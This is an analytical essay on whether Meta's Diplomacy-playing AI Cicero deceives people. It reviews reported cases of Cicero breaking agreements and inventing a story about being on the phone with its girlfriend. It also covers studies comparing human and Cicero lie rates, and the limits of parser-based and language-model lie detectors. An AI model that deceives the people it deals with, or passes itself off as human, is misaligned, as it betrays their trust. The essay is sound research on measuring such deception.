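That reply is probably less reliable than the promise. The planner predicts what other players will do, so it may have predicted that Russia would attack, but the language model doesn't receive the planner's reasons for past moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their system had limited ability to explain its actions. The reply is best read as the kind of thing a human would say after breaking an agreement, and it could be true or false. According to Vice, Meta had presented Cicero's apologies and explanations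 for its land grabs as a way to keep good relations with other players.

The last case is a false statement about Cicero's personal life rather than its moves. Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when it came back, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This wasn't part of a plan, because Cicero's intents contain only orders. Brown and colleagues knew that the model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet".

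Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped Cicero by making the player more confident that it was human. That is possible, but Meta had already created the false belief by entering Cicero in the league without telling opponents which games had an AI in them. Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected players to treat a known AI differently. It told them after the experiment ended.

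### How Meta answered the charge

Most of Meta's statements about Cicero's honesty came before Park and colleagues published, so they are not replies to these cases. The research team took questions on Reddit in December 2022 under the name MetaAI_Official. One member wrote that Cicero doesn't always follow through because it may change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff agreed that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and "genuinely" changed its plan later.

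Park and colleagues also quote Mike Lewis, another member of the team, as claiming that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". The LessWrong essay quotes more of Lewis's post, which continues, "However, sometimes it changes its mind". That sentence makes Lewis's claim much weaker than the shorter quotation suggests. It also makes the claim very hard to test from transcripts, since any betrayal could be a change of mind.

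Goff's version is too generous to Cicero. In the five games that Meta used to set the filter, about 2 per cent of Cicero's messages didn't match its plan at the time it sent them. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves write that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans. These messages may well have been accidental, but they were not honest statements followed by a change of mind.

Goff later told Vice that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, even when it openly told players it was attacking them. Goff said Cicero had learned "on its own" not to volunteer information, though it usually answered direct questions honestly. But at least some of that reticence probably came from the value filter, which Meta's engineers added.

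The published tests don't show that honesty helped Cicero win. In simulated games against six copies of a program that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent, and a version with no intents or filters scored 35.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues warn that large numbers of friendly messages easily won over these opponents, and that removing the filters let Cicero send more. The result therefore doesn't support Goff's claim, but it is only weak evidence against it.

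Meta responded to the later press coverage in a statement carried by FinTech Weekly. A spokesperson called Cicero "purely a research project", with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and said that Meta had no plans to use the research. That may reassure people who worry about Cicero's methods turning up in other products, but it doesn't address what happened to England.

### What selected examples can show

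The examples show that Cicero deceived people, at least in the sense Park and colleagues use for individual cases. This refutes Vice's statement that "Cicero does not lie". The examples are weaker evidence against Meta's phrase "largely honest", which allows for exceptions, because Park and colleagues say only that they found "numerous examples".

The examples also don't show how Cicero came to behave this way. In their online summary, Park and colleagues write that Cicero "has learned to systematically deceive other players". Meta trained Cicero's strategy by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts towards what works. But those games included no conversation, so Cicero was never rewarded for a successful lie. Its language came from imitating people, and its betrayals could come from that imitation, from changes of plan, or from filters that held back inconvenient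 truths.

A few examples also cannot show that Cicero deceived people more often than humans do. At the rate from the 2020 study, human players who sent as many messages as Cicero would have marked about 270 of them as lies. Someone searching those messages for striking betrayals would easily have found four, but Park and colleagues did not search the human players' messages in the same way.

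## What happened when Cicero and humans were measured in the same games?

In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues checked Cicero's honesty and people's in the same way. They ran 24 games in which humans and copies of Cicero played together, then compared all the players' messages with their orders.

### Twenty-four games with a known bot

Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. In total, humans filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums, including groups on Discord and Reddit. Some were top players, and some people played more than once.

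The researchers paid players at least $70 for a game of about three hours. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve more games in the same format, in which players got a $70 gift card and up to $29 more for playing well. Neither paper reports a bonus for successful lies like the one in the 2020 study, so these players had less reason to label a borderline message as a lie.

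The games were also much faster than those of 2020, some of which lasted a month. Most ended after fourteen movement turns of ten minutes each, which left little time to build an ally's trust before betraying it. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the number of messages in the early turns might have overwhelmed inexperienced players, and that fifteen-minute turns might have improved the conversation.

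Unlike Meta, the researchers told players in advance that they would face a computer, and asked them to guess whether each opponent was human.

At the start of each turn, before any talking, human players entered their planned orders. They then labelled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

Cicero sent 20,270 messages, about 205 per seat, and the humans sent 7,395, about 107 per seat. About two-thirds of Cicero's messages went to other copies of Cicero.

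### How the software finds a broken commitment

Checking over 27,000 messages against the orders by hand would have taken a very long time, so Wongkamjan and colleagues used their move parser, which translates English into a formal notation called Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR). They added Diplomacy vocabulary to the notation, with entries for allying, demilitarising a border, and gaining or losing a supply centre.

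Suppose England writes to Germany, "You can steal STP from Russia if you're in SWE next turn. I will support you there." STP and SWE are St Petersburg and Sweden. The software replaces pronouns with country names, so "I" becomes England, and replaces some abbreviations with full names. The parser then produces a structure in which England supports Germany in Sweden. A human reader would look at the map to work out which units this means. If Germany agrees, the software checks Germany's final orders for its fleet's move to Sweden and records a broken commitment if the move isn't there.

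The team trained and tested the parser on the 8,878 annotated utterances, all from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected. Only 598 of these contained complete information about a move or agreement. Another 3,306 left out details such as the unit's type, location or nationality, and 562 were agreements that didn't say what the player was agreeing to. The team split the utterances by game into training, validation and test sets, so the test utterances came from games the parser hadn't trained on.

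They scored the parser with SMATCH, which measures how much two AMR structures overlap and gives identical structures 100. An existing general-purpose parser scored 22.8 on Diplomacy messages. Training it on the annotated games raised the score to 61.9, and adding the sender's and recipient's names and the substitutions described above raised it to 66.6.

Two sentences with the same meaning can have somewhat different structures, so this score doesn't mean that the parser got a third of the moves wrong. Gu and colleagues used SMATCH to compare "bounce in Galicia again?" with "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?", and the pair scored only 0.74, or 74 on the same scale. A better test of the software is whether it flags the right messages.

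### How well it worked

Wongkamjan and colleagues had experts read 4,792 messages from humans and Cicero, and the experts judged 28 of them to be lies. The software flagged 20 of those 28 as broken commitments, for a recall of 0.71. It also flagged 19 messages that the experts did not consider lies, so its precision was 0.51, which the researchers say was lower than they had expected.

Some of the false alarms came from bad translations. In one game, Turkey wrote to Italy, "If you retreat from Serbia into Budapest, then I'm in". Italy answered that it would do so if its unit was forced out of Serbia. The parser dropped the condition and read the reply as a promise to move to Serbia. When Italy didn't move there, the software recorded a broken commitment. The parser also sometimes misread short replies such as "Sure" by inventing a move that the player had supposedly agreed to.

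The published check of the parser combines messages from humans and Cicero, so it doesn't show whether the parser made more mistakes with one than with the other. It may have made more with Cicero, because it was trained only on human messages and Cicero doesn't write quite as people do.

The software also misses any lie that isn't about a move. In another game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human playing Italy. The human replied "Of course!" and said they were open to working together against Austria. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception, but the human had named no move, so the software had nothing to compare with Italy's orders.

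The software can miss even a lie about a move if the players reach their agreement over several messages, because it looks back only one message. In one long exchange, France and Germany agreed to keep their units out of their border area, which includes the Ruhr. Germany then moved into the Ruhr, and the software didn't flag it.

Even if the software parsed every message perfectly, it would miss most human lies, because they aren't about moves. *Should I Trust You?*, a 2025 follow-up by much of the same team, sorts the 842 self-labelled lies in the 2020 games by type. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. The rest included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information, along with 459 that the researchers classed simply as "other".

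The follow-up also tested a different detector, which uses Cicero's estimates of each position's value to judge whether an offer is too good to be true. In a sample of 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it missed 61. The main obstacle was that many lies contained no explicit move, and in 41 of the missed lies the software found no proposal to evaluate. The researchers corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, but this raised recall only from 0.24 to 0.30.

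Asking a language model to find the lies didn't work well either. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to judge the messages directly, it flagged 45.5 per cent of them, but fewer than one in ten of the flagged messages were lies according to their senders.

### What each measure showed

Wongkamjan and colleagues published these results for the 24 games:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Self-labelled lies | Perceived lies | Broken commitments |
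|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (3.7% of all human messages) | Not collected | 63 (1.2%) |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 45 (0.6% of all human messages) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | Not collected | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | Not collected | Not collected | 77 (0.57%) |

The combined message counts in the table exceed the totals given elsewhere in the paper by 32 for humans and 9 for Cicero. These differences are too small to affect the comparison.

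Humans marked 318 of their own messages, or 4.3 per cent, as lies. That is close to the 4.9 per cent across all twelve 2020 games, even though the 2024 games were much faster, the opponents were mostly software and the instructions defined lies more broadly. There is no comparable figure for Cicero because nobody asked it to label its messages, so the missing figure does not show that it told no lies.

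Humans sent six times as many admitted lies to Cicero as to each other. The published percentages somewhat exaggerate how much more readily they lied to Cicero, because both use all 7,395 human messages as the denominator and humans sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. That difference in volume doesn't account for the whole gap.

Players marked 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. These marks are poor evidence of actual lying, though, because the senders themselves had marked only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies.

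Players may have marked some of Cicero's messages as lies because they made no sense. Incoming messages had no "neutral" option, so players had to mark a confusing one as either true or a lie. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, told Lee that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage", made up of things Diplomacy players have said before. An ally that sends nonsensical messages is hard to trust, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. In a survey after the games, with 42 responses to most questions, 45 per cent agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and only 17 per cent said the same of the AI players. About half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs.

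The software's results point the other way. Of the 2,276 messages humans sent to other humans, 35 (1.5 per cent) contained a promised move that the sender didn't order. The rate for Cicero's messages to humans was about half that, at 0.76 per cent. Humans' messages to Cicero also had a higher rate than Cicero's, at 1.2 per cent.

These rates come from small numbers of messages, and the experts' check suggests that many of the flagged messages were not lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues show the variation between games with error bars of one standard deviation but don't report a significance test for the difference between humans and Cicero. They think the rates are low because both humans and Cicero go back and forth a lot before settling on anything definite enough for the software to check.

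### How playing against Cicero may have changed the humans

The human rates come from people who knew they were playing against software and were usually losing to it. Both facts could have affected how honest they were.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good, because it had more than half the seats. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than humans playing the same country. The difference was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0). In the later games that Gu and colleagues ran, Cicero won eight out of twelve, even though the human players got advice from a version of Cicero on some turns.

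A player whose position is collapsing might well break a promise to an ally to save a home supply centre, while keeping promises is easier for a player who is comfortably ahead. Some of the difference in broken commitments could therefore come from the humans' weaker positions. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't compare humans and Cicero in equally good positions, so there is no way to tell how much.

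Cicero's success is also weak evidence that it was good at talking. The team ran 180 games with only copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. In some games they wrote normally, in some they could send only messages about game actions, and in some they sent random messages from old games. The best of these conditions yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more. On its project page, the University of Maryland attributes Cicero's wins to superhuman strategy, not superhuman communication. However, the games between copies of Cicero don't show that talk is useless to it against people, since a human might respond to a friendly message that another copy would ignore.

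Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that players could "reliably (but not perfectly)" identify Cicero. The average F-score rose from 0.58 at the end of the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better.

But 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds, because Cicero controlled roughly two-thirds of the opponents that each human faced. If the score measures how well players picked out the bots, someone who called every opponent a bot would have found all of them with a precision of about two-thirds, and would have scored close to 0.8. The rise during the game could partly reflect players becoming more willing to guess "bot". Only 29 per cent of the players who answered the survey agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

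The admitted lies are better evidence that players could often tell Cicero from humans, because players who had no idea which opponents were human would have had less reason to lie so much more to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed it doesn't hold grudges. That is plausible, since fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons to be honest in Diplomacy. Players might also find it easier to press the "lie" button when the victim is a machine, or they may have needed to deceive Cicero more often because it was the strongest opponent on the board.

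Lee goes a little further and writes that humans lied more to Cicero "once they recognized it as an AI". The published counts don't show this, because they group lies by who received them, not by whom the sender thought they were writing to, and they don't compare players' behaviour before and after they identified Cicero.

Although humans lied more to Cicero than to each other, they broke commitments to it at a slightly lower rate, 1.2 per cent against 1.5. This could be because the extra lies were about alliances and intentions, which the software doesn't check. The difference may also be too small to mean anything.

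These games are not a substitute for games with only human players, because Cicero played most of the other powers even when one human wrote to another. Two humans who recognised each other as human might also have had good reason to cooperate.

### Why the authors call humans more deceptive

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that "humans are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero". They measured persuasion separately, by whether players changed their planned orders to follow a suggestion. Humans succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other humans, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent.

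The claim about deception is based on broken commitments per message, because Cicero did not label its own lies for comparison and the perceived lies support the opposite conclusion.

This measure covers what Cicero said about its own orders for the current turn, the subject on which it was designed to be most honest. A low rate of broken commitments about that turn is therefore roughly what one would expect, although Cicero could still change its plan after sending a message. The software mostly can't check what Cicero said about alliances or later turns, and the planner had no comparable control over those statements. One example is the demilitarised zone that Cicero agreed with England.

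The software also misses false promises of alliance made by humans, so the gap between humans and Cicero might shrink or grow if the software could count them. Still, in these 24 games, the software flagged a smaller share of Cicero's messages than of the humans' for promising moves that the sender didn't make. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe this in their abstract as the AI's "difficulty with deception", which suggests that Cicero tried to deceive people and failed. But a program designed to report its planned moves could produce the same low rate without any such difficulty.

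## Why do senders, receivers, experts and software disagree about which messages are lies?

The people who labelled messages in the 24 Cicero games mostly marked different ones as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Diplomacy experts label a sample of messages, and their appendix compares the experts' labels with the others. The table below gives the counts from that comparison, along with the overlap between senders' and receivers' labels for all messages between humans. The paper doesn't report the last column, which is calculated from the counts.

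| Labels compared | Messages | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second | Flagged by both | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders and experts | 1,611 | 75 | 16 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Receivers and experts | 1,868 | 289 | 12 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Senders and receivers | 2,276 | 45 | 162 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Software and experts | 4,792 | 39 | 28 | 20 | 0.59 |

The experts confirmed only 3 of the 75 messages that senders in the sample marked as lies. They also flagged 13 messages that the senders had not marked as lies. They confirmed 5 of the 289 messages that receivers suspected.

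Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. Senders and experts gave the same label to 1,526 of 1,611 messages, or 94.7 per cent, which sounds impressive. But both thought that hardly any of the messages were lies, so they would have agreed on 94.4 per cent even if each had picked the same number of lies at random. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

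κ = (0.9472 − 0.9444) / (1 − 0.9444) ≈ 0.05

Kappa is low partly because senders marked 75 messages as lies and the experts marked only 16. Even if all 16 had been among the senders' 75, kappa would have been only 0.34.

Receivers in the 2024 games did little better than chance at spotting the lies that other humans admitted to. They caught 5 of 45, and would have caught about 3 by marking the same number of messages at random. Players in 2020 caught about three times as many as they would have by chance. The 2024 players had only ten minutes a turn and were also trying to work out who was a bot, which may explain the difference.

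### What the experts labelled

According to the captions in the appendix, the experts judged whether each message was a lie, not whether it broke a commitment. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't say what definition of a lie the experts used, whether the experts could see the players' final orders, or whether they labelled the messages before seeing what the software had flagged.

The experts seem to have defined a lie narrowly, as something close to a broken commitment. They called only 0.6 per cent of all the messages lies, while human senders marked 4.7 per cent of their own messages in the sample as lies. The experts also agreed far more closely with the software, which checks only moves, than with the players.

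Peskov and colleagues thought that outsiders can't accurately judge what a player intended. If so, the experts' failure to confirm 72 of the lies doesn't mean the senders mislabeled them. A sender's admission of deceiving an ally is better evidence of intent than an expert's inability to see anything wrong. But the orders show whether the sender kept a promise, regardless of how the sender labeled the message.

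Wongkamjan and colleagues use the comparison partly to check the players' labels, and write that human lie annotation "is not always correct". That is a fair criticism of receivers' labels, since receivers were guessing, but applying it to senders' labels confuses what senders meant with what they later did.

### Lies that leave no trace in the orders

Many lies in Diplomacy are about relationships. In one exchange from the 2024 games, a human playing Austria asked England whether Germany would work with it against France, and England replied that it "would be great if we team up". Wongkamjan and colleagues describe this as Austria deceiving England about an alliance. But Austria only paid a compliment and asked two questions, so no order could contradict its messages. An expert who didn't know Austria's plans would also have had little reason to flag them as lies.

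Lies like this are probably the main reason the experts confirmed so few of the senders' lie labels, although nobody has published a breakdown of the 72 unconfirmed labels. The broad instructions to players probably contributed too, since an expert might not call hedging a lie.

*Should I Trust You?* classifies only about a third of the lies from the 2020 games as lies about moves, but the true share could be quite different. It put a lie in that category if the message contained one of seven words, including "support", "move" and "attack". This rule would miss a lie like "I'm going to Belgium" and wrongly include one like "I support your idea".

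Some lies in the 2020 data are about past orders. One player apologised for a move by saying they had entered their orders earlier and "forgot to change them", but marked the message as a lie. Even an expert with the complete record of the game couldn't tell this excuse from a real slip.

### Promises that senders marked as true

The 13 messages that only the experts flagged probably include promises the senders meant when they made them. In one of the 2024 games, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France answered "Yes, we can do that", marked the message as true, then moved into Burgundy. In another, England told Germany it was holding London and marked the message as true, but the army in London moved to Edinburgh. The software flagged both messages.

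Wongkamjan and colleagues think that players like these were honest at first and broke their word later. That is plausible, but the record would look the same if France had been lying and either pressed the wrong button or didn't want to admit it. The table only separates messages marked as lies from the rest, so some of the 13 senders may have chosen "neutral".

### Mistakes by the software

Other disagreements come from the move parser. It dropped the condition from Italy's promise about Serbia and so recorded a broken commitment that no human reader would have seen. Parser errors can also hide lies. In one example from *Should I Trust You?*, Germany lied about where its armies in Kiel and Munich were going, but the parser got the moves wrong, so the detector that relied on it missed the lie.

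Short agreements are hard to interpret because the details of the promise are in the other player's message. Just before the exchange about London, Germany had said it would try to move to the English Channel, and England had replied "Sure". A human reader can see that England promised at most to stay out of the way. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't say how the software parsed this reply, but for replies like it, the parser sometimes outputs a move the player never promised.

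### What receivers can see

Receivers don't know the sender's plans and have to decide whether a message is a lie before anyone reveals their orders. But they also talk to the other players, so they can catch lies that are hard to detect from a single conversation. In one of the 2020 games, a player wrote, "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort." The recipient correctly marked this as a lie, but the best detection program that Peskov and colleagues built missed it. The program used the conversation between the two players and their relative strength, but it had no access to what Turkey had told the recipient.

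In the two test games, the program caught 38 of the 207 self-labelled lies and human recipients caught 42, but only 10 lies were caught by both. Half of those 10 contained the word "support", which was rare in the other lies. Both missed 137. People and software seem to agree most when a lie is about a specific move, which fits the agreement between the experts and the software in 2024.

### Why Cicero's messages are harder to label

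The closest thing Cicero has to a sender's label is the plan behind each message. Judged against those plans, nearly all of its messages would count as true, which fits Goff's remarks in the MetaAI_Official answers.

Wongkamjan and colleagues logged 2,632 of Cicero's plans, about one for every eight messages it sent. They used the plans to measure whether other players had persuaded Cicero to change its orders, but did not publish a comparison of the plans with Cicero's own messages. Such a comparison would be the closest thing to a self-labelled lie rate for Cicero, but it would need the plan that was current when Cicero wrote each message.

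In the available labels, players suspected Cicero of lying far more often than the experts did. Cicero sent three-quarters of the messages that humans received across the study, so it probably sent most of the 289 suspected lies in the sample. The experts confirmed only 5 of those 289. They flagged 1.0 per cent of the messages that humans sent and 0.6 per cent of those they received. This difference is in the same direction as in the software's results, but it is based on 16 and 12 flagged messages respectively, and some of the received messages came from other humans.

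Players may have suspected Cicero so often because they knew a bot was present, and people treat bots differently. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown et al., 2022) reports that in an earlier experiment without conversation, a number of players said they had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. Such players might also be quick to mark a bot's messages as lies. The 2024 players guessed which opponents were human, so the researchers could check whether players marked more of Cicero's messages as lies once they thought it was a bot. The researchers haven't published that comparison.

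Players could also have mistaken Cicero's errors for lies. Bakhtin and colleagues report that 87.3 per cent of the unfiltered messages in Meta's test were consistent with the state of the game, so about one in eight was not. The filters should have removed some of the inconsistent ones in real games, but a player who read that a fleet was somewhere it wasn't could reasonably have marked the message as a lie.

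Cicero could also persist in its errors. Sondej's *Escalation and stubbornness caused by hallucination* describes how Cicero's language model could lose track of the plan and start arguing for something nonsensical. May told Lee that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". A reply that ignores a player's question can easily seem evasive, even if the program isn't hiding anything.

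Invented facts are harder to classify. Cicero falsely said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, and a human who made up that excuse would be lying. The software would not flag this message because it contains no move. A receiver might or might not believe it, and an expert's answer would depend on whether they think a lie requires intent. Players marked 1,005 of Cicero's messages as lies. These may include invented facts, broken promises and wrong guesses, but nobody has published a breakdown.

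### How mixing labels changes the answer

The labels disagree so much that comparing Cicero's lie rate under one kind of label with humans' lie rate under another can produce almost any result. The table uses only published rates from the 24 games.

| Rate for Cicero | Rate for humans | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived lies, 14.4% | Self-labelled lies, 4.3% | Cicero lies 3.3 times as often |
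| Perceived lies, 14.4% | Perceived lies, 7.1% | Cicero lies twice as often |
| Broken commitments, 0.76% | Broken commitments, 1.5% | Humans lie twice as often |
| Broken commitments, 0.76% | Self-labelled lies, 4.3% | Humans lie 5.7 times as often |

The comparisons in the first and last rows are invalid. The first row compares the lies people suspected Cicero of telling with the lies humans admitted to. The last compares the few Cicero promises that software could check with every kind of lie that humans were willing to report. The middle rows use the same label for Cicero and humans, but they give different results for who lies more.

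Writers can easily mix labels without noticing. Lee writes that the study found human players "more intentionally deceptive" than Cicero, but that finding is based on broken commitments, which don't show whether a player intended to deceive.

### Can software find the lies that people admit to?

If a detector matched senders' own labels, researchers could apply it to players that can't label their messages. *Should I Trust You?* attempts to match those labels for human lies with a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true.

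Suppose player *j* proposes a deal to player *i*. Let *â*ᵢ and *â*ⱼ be the orders that the deal requires of each of them. Let *a*ᵢ be what *i* would otherwise have ordered, and *a*ⱼ what *j* might order instead of keeping the deal. Cicero's value function *u* estimates how well each player will do after a given combination of orders. The detector calculates three quantities:

Bait = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ)

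Switch = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

Edge = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

Bait is how much the recipient gains by accepting if the proposer is honest. Switch is how much the recipient loses if the proposer cheats. Edge is how much a cheating proposer gains from the recipient's cooperation.

In the paper's example, Austria begs Italy to support its unit in Serbia against Turkey while planning to take Trieste from Italy. The bait is 0.054, which is how much better Italy does by helping than by attacking Vienna if Austria is honest. If Austria attacks Trieste, Italy ends up 0.102 worse off than under the deal, while Austria's edge is only 0.011.

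The detector passes these numbers to a small neural network, along with a numerical summary of the message's wording from BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained the network on 344 messages that experts had annotated with the moves under negotiation, plus 1,500 without expert annotation. The table gives the results for the 1,000 test messages, 80 of which were lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
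|---|---|---|
| Bait, switch and edge with the wording | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Bait, switch and edge with fixed thresholds, no wording | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama, asked whether the sender is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.55 |
| Llama, comparing messages with predicted orders | 0.15 | 0.065 |
| Human recipients in 2020 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The full detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. In the other, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. The detector correctly identified that Germany could gain in the short term by betraying Russia, but Germany kept its word, so the message was not a lie.

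A precision of 0.95 is excellent, but with only 20 flagged messages the true figure could be as low as about 0.75. The game calculations did poorly on their own, and the paper doesn't report results for the wording alone, so it is unclear how much the calculations contributed. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a similar but stronger model, raised recall to 0.41 and lowered precision to 0.77, so the choice of language model also mattered.

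The researchers also ran the detector on Meta's much larger collection of online games, where it flagged 1.4 per cent of messages. Nobody had labelled lies in those games, so reviewers read the earlier messages and the final orders to decide whether the sender had deceived the recipient. They agreed with 73 per cent of the flags. This doesn't necessarily mean that the detector did worse than on the 2020 games, because the reviewers checked promises against orders, while the 95 per cent figure uses the senders' own labels.

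### What this means for using a language model as a judge

Llama's results matter because later studies of AI players have used language models as judges. The researchers gave Llama the board, the message history and the orders that Cicero predicted the sender would give, and asked whether the sender was being deceptive. Llama flagged 55 per cent of the lies, but it also flagged 45 per cent of the true messages (412 of 920). If it made the same errors with an AI player that never lied, it would flag nearly half of that player's messages.

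Some of Llama's mistakes came from misunderstanding the game. In one case, France offered to support a fleet's move, and Cicero predicted that France's army in Munich would hold. Llama misread the hold order as an attack on Germany and concluded that France was contradicting itself. Asking Llama to reason step by step didn't fix how it compared messages with predicted orders. Giving it the bait, switch and edge values made it flag even more true messages.

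The question in the published prompt, whether Italy "is being deceptive", was also vague, with no definition of the term and no reference to a particular message. A player planning a betrayal could reasonably count as deceptive throughout a conversation, even if every message in it is true. The researchers scored the answers against labels for individual messages, so some false alarms may reflect a different idea of deception.

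Much stronger models than this small version of Llama now exist, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. But a stronger judge would still need testing on messages with reliable labels, and in these studies only the human messages have labels from their senders. A judge that did well on those might still do badly on an AI player's messages, because it could mistake a confused message for a lie or trust a false one because it was fluent.

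A judge that relies on Cicero's predictions would also probably make Cicero look more honest than a human who behaved equally well but planned differently. It would compare Cicero's messages with the orders that Cicero's software predicts, and Cicero writes its messages from a plan produced by much the same software, so the two would tend to match.

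## Does the comparison change with the denominator or with correction for labelling errors?

Both the denominator and correction for labelling errors can change the comparison a good deal. Per message, the software flagged about twice as many broken commitments from humans as from Cicero. With other reasonable choices, the gap grows to three to one, nearly closes, or reverses. Wongkamjan and colleagues published the counts behind all these results, but most of the rates below are not in their paper and were newly calculated from those counts.

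### Lies to Cicero and lies to people

Humans sent 273 self-labelled lies to Cicero and 45 to each other. The published rates of 3.7 and 0.6 per cent divide both by all human messages. To see how readily they lied to each kind of opponent, divide by the messages they sent to that kind of opponent:

To Cicero: 273 / 5,151 = 5.3%

To other humans: 45 / 2,276 = 2.0%

The ratio falls from about 6 to 2.7. Wongkamjan and colleagues did calculate perceived lies in this second way, so their two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. The published subtotals include 32 surplus messages, and removing them from either group would leave the ratio between 2.6 and 2.7.

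The new rates also change how these games compare with the 2020 games, in which all the players were human and marked 4.9 per cent of their messages as lies. The 2024 players lied to Cicero at about that rate, but to each other in only 2.0 per cent of messages. Their overall rate of 4.3 per cent is close to the 2020 rate only because it averages these two. The humans in 2024 were outnumbered by copies of a strong program and may have stuck together, so 2.0 per cent is probably a low estimate of how much people lie to each other in an ordinary game.

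### Messages, games and opponents

Cicero sent about 205 messages per player-game and humans about 107, so the choice of denominator matters a lot for broken commitments.

| Broken commitments per | Humans | Cicero | Humans relative to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, all recipients | 98 / 7,427 = 1.32% | 130 / 20,279 = 0.64% | 2.1 times |
| Message to a human | 35 / 2,276 = 1.54% | 53 / 6,960 = 0.76% | 2.0 times |
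| Player-game | 98 / 69 = 1.42 | 130 / 99 = 1.31 | 1.1 times |
| Human opponent per game | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 1.1 to 1.4 times |

The per-message rate helps someone who has just received a message judge how likely it is to contain a promise the sender won't keep. The player-game rate is the number of broken promises to expect from one player over a whole game. Cicero broke half as many promises per message as human players did but sent nearly twice as many messages, so the totals are almost equal.

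But 77 of Cicero's 130 broken commitments were to other copies of Cicero. The last row of the table leaves these out and shows how many commitments a player broke, on average, to each human opponent over a game. The paper doesn't give the number of such pairings, but humans filled 69 seats across 24 games, with two to four in each game, so there were between 132 and 152 cases of one human facing another and between 262 and 282 of Cicero facing a human. On this measure, humans still broke more commitments than Cicero did, by between 14 and 41 per cent.

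For perceived lies, counting per opponent instead of per message has the opposite effect: it widens the gap between Cicero and humans. Players marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as other people's messages, but over a whole game they marked about three to three and a half times as many messages from each Cicero opponent as from each human opponent.

The number of messages or games doesn't show how many chances a player had to break a promise. Small talk lowers the per-message rate, and a player who promises nothing will have a per-game rate of zero. Humans playing Austria or Turkey finished with about one supply centre on average, which supports only one unit, so by then they had few moves to make promises about.

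A per-promise rate would avoid these problems. The software has to identify a promised move before checking it, so it could also have counted kept promises, but Wongkamjan and colleagues published only the broken ones. The closest figure they report is the share of messages that tried to persuade someone to make a particular move, which was about 8 per cent for both humans and Cicero. If promises were as common as these attempts, humans broke about one in six and Cicero about one in twelve. This is only an illustration, because asking for a move is different from promising one. But for the per-promise rates to be equal, humans' messages would have to contain checkable promises twice as often as Cicero's, and nothing in the persuasion figures suggests that they did.

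### Subtracting the software's mistakes

The software misses some lies and flags some messages that aren't lies. If you know how often it makes each mistake, you can estimate the share of messages that were lies from the share it flagged. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

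Flagged messages are a mixture of lies that the software caught and innocent messages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the experts' check, the software caught 20 of 28 lies, for a recall of 71.4 per cent. It also flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that the experts did not consider lies, for a false-positive rate of 0.40 per cent. For messages sent to humans, the corrected rates are:

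Humans: (1.54 − 0.40) / (71.4 − 0.40) = 1.60%

Cicero: (0.76 − 0.40) / (71.4 − 0.40) = 0.51%

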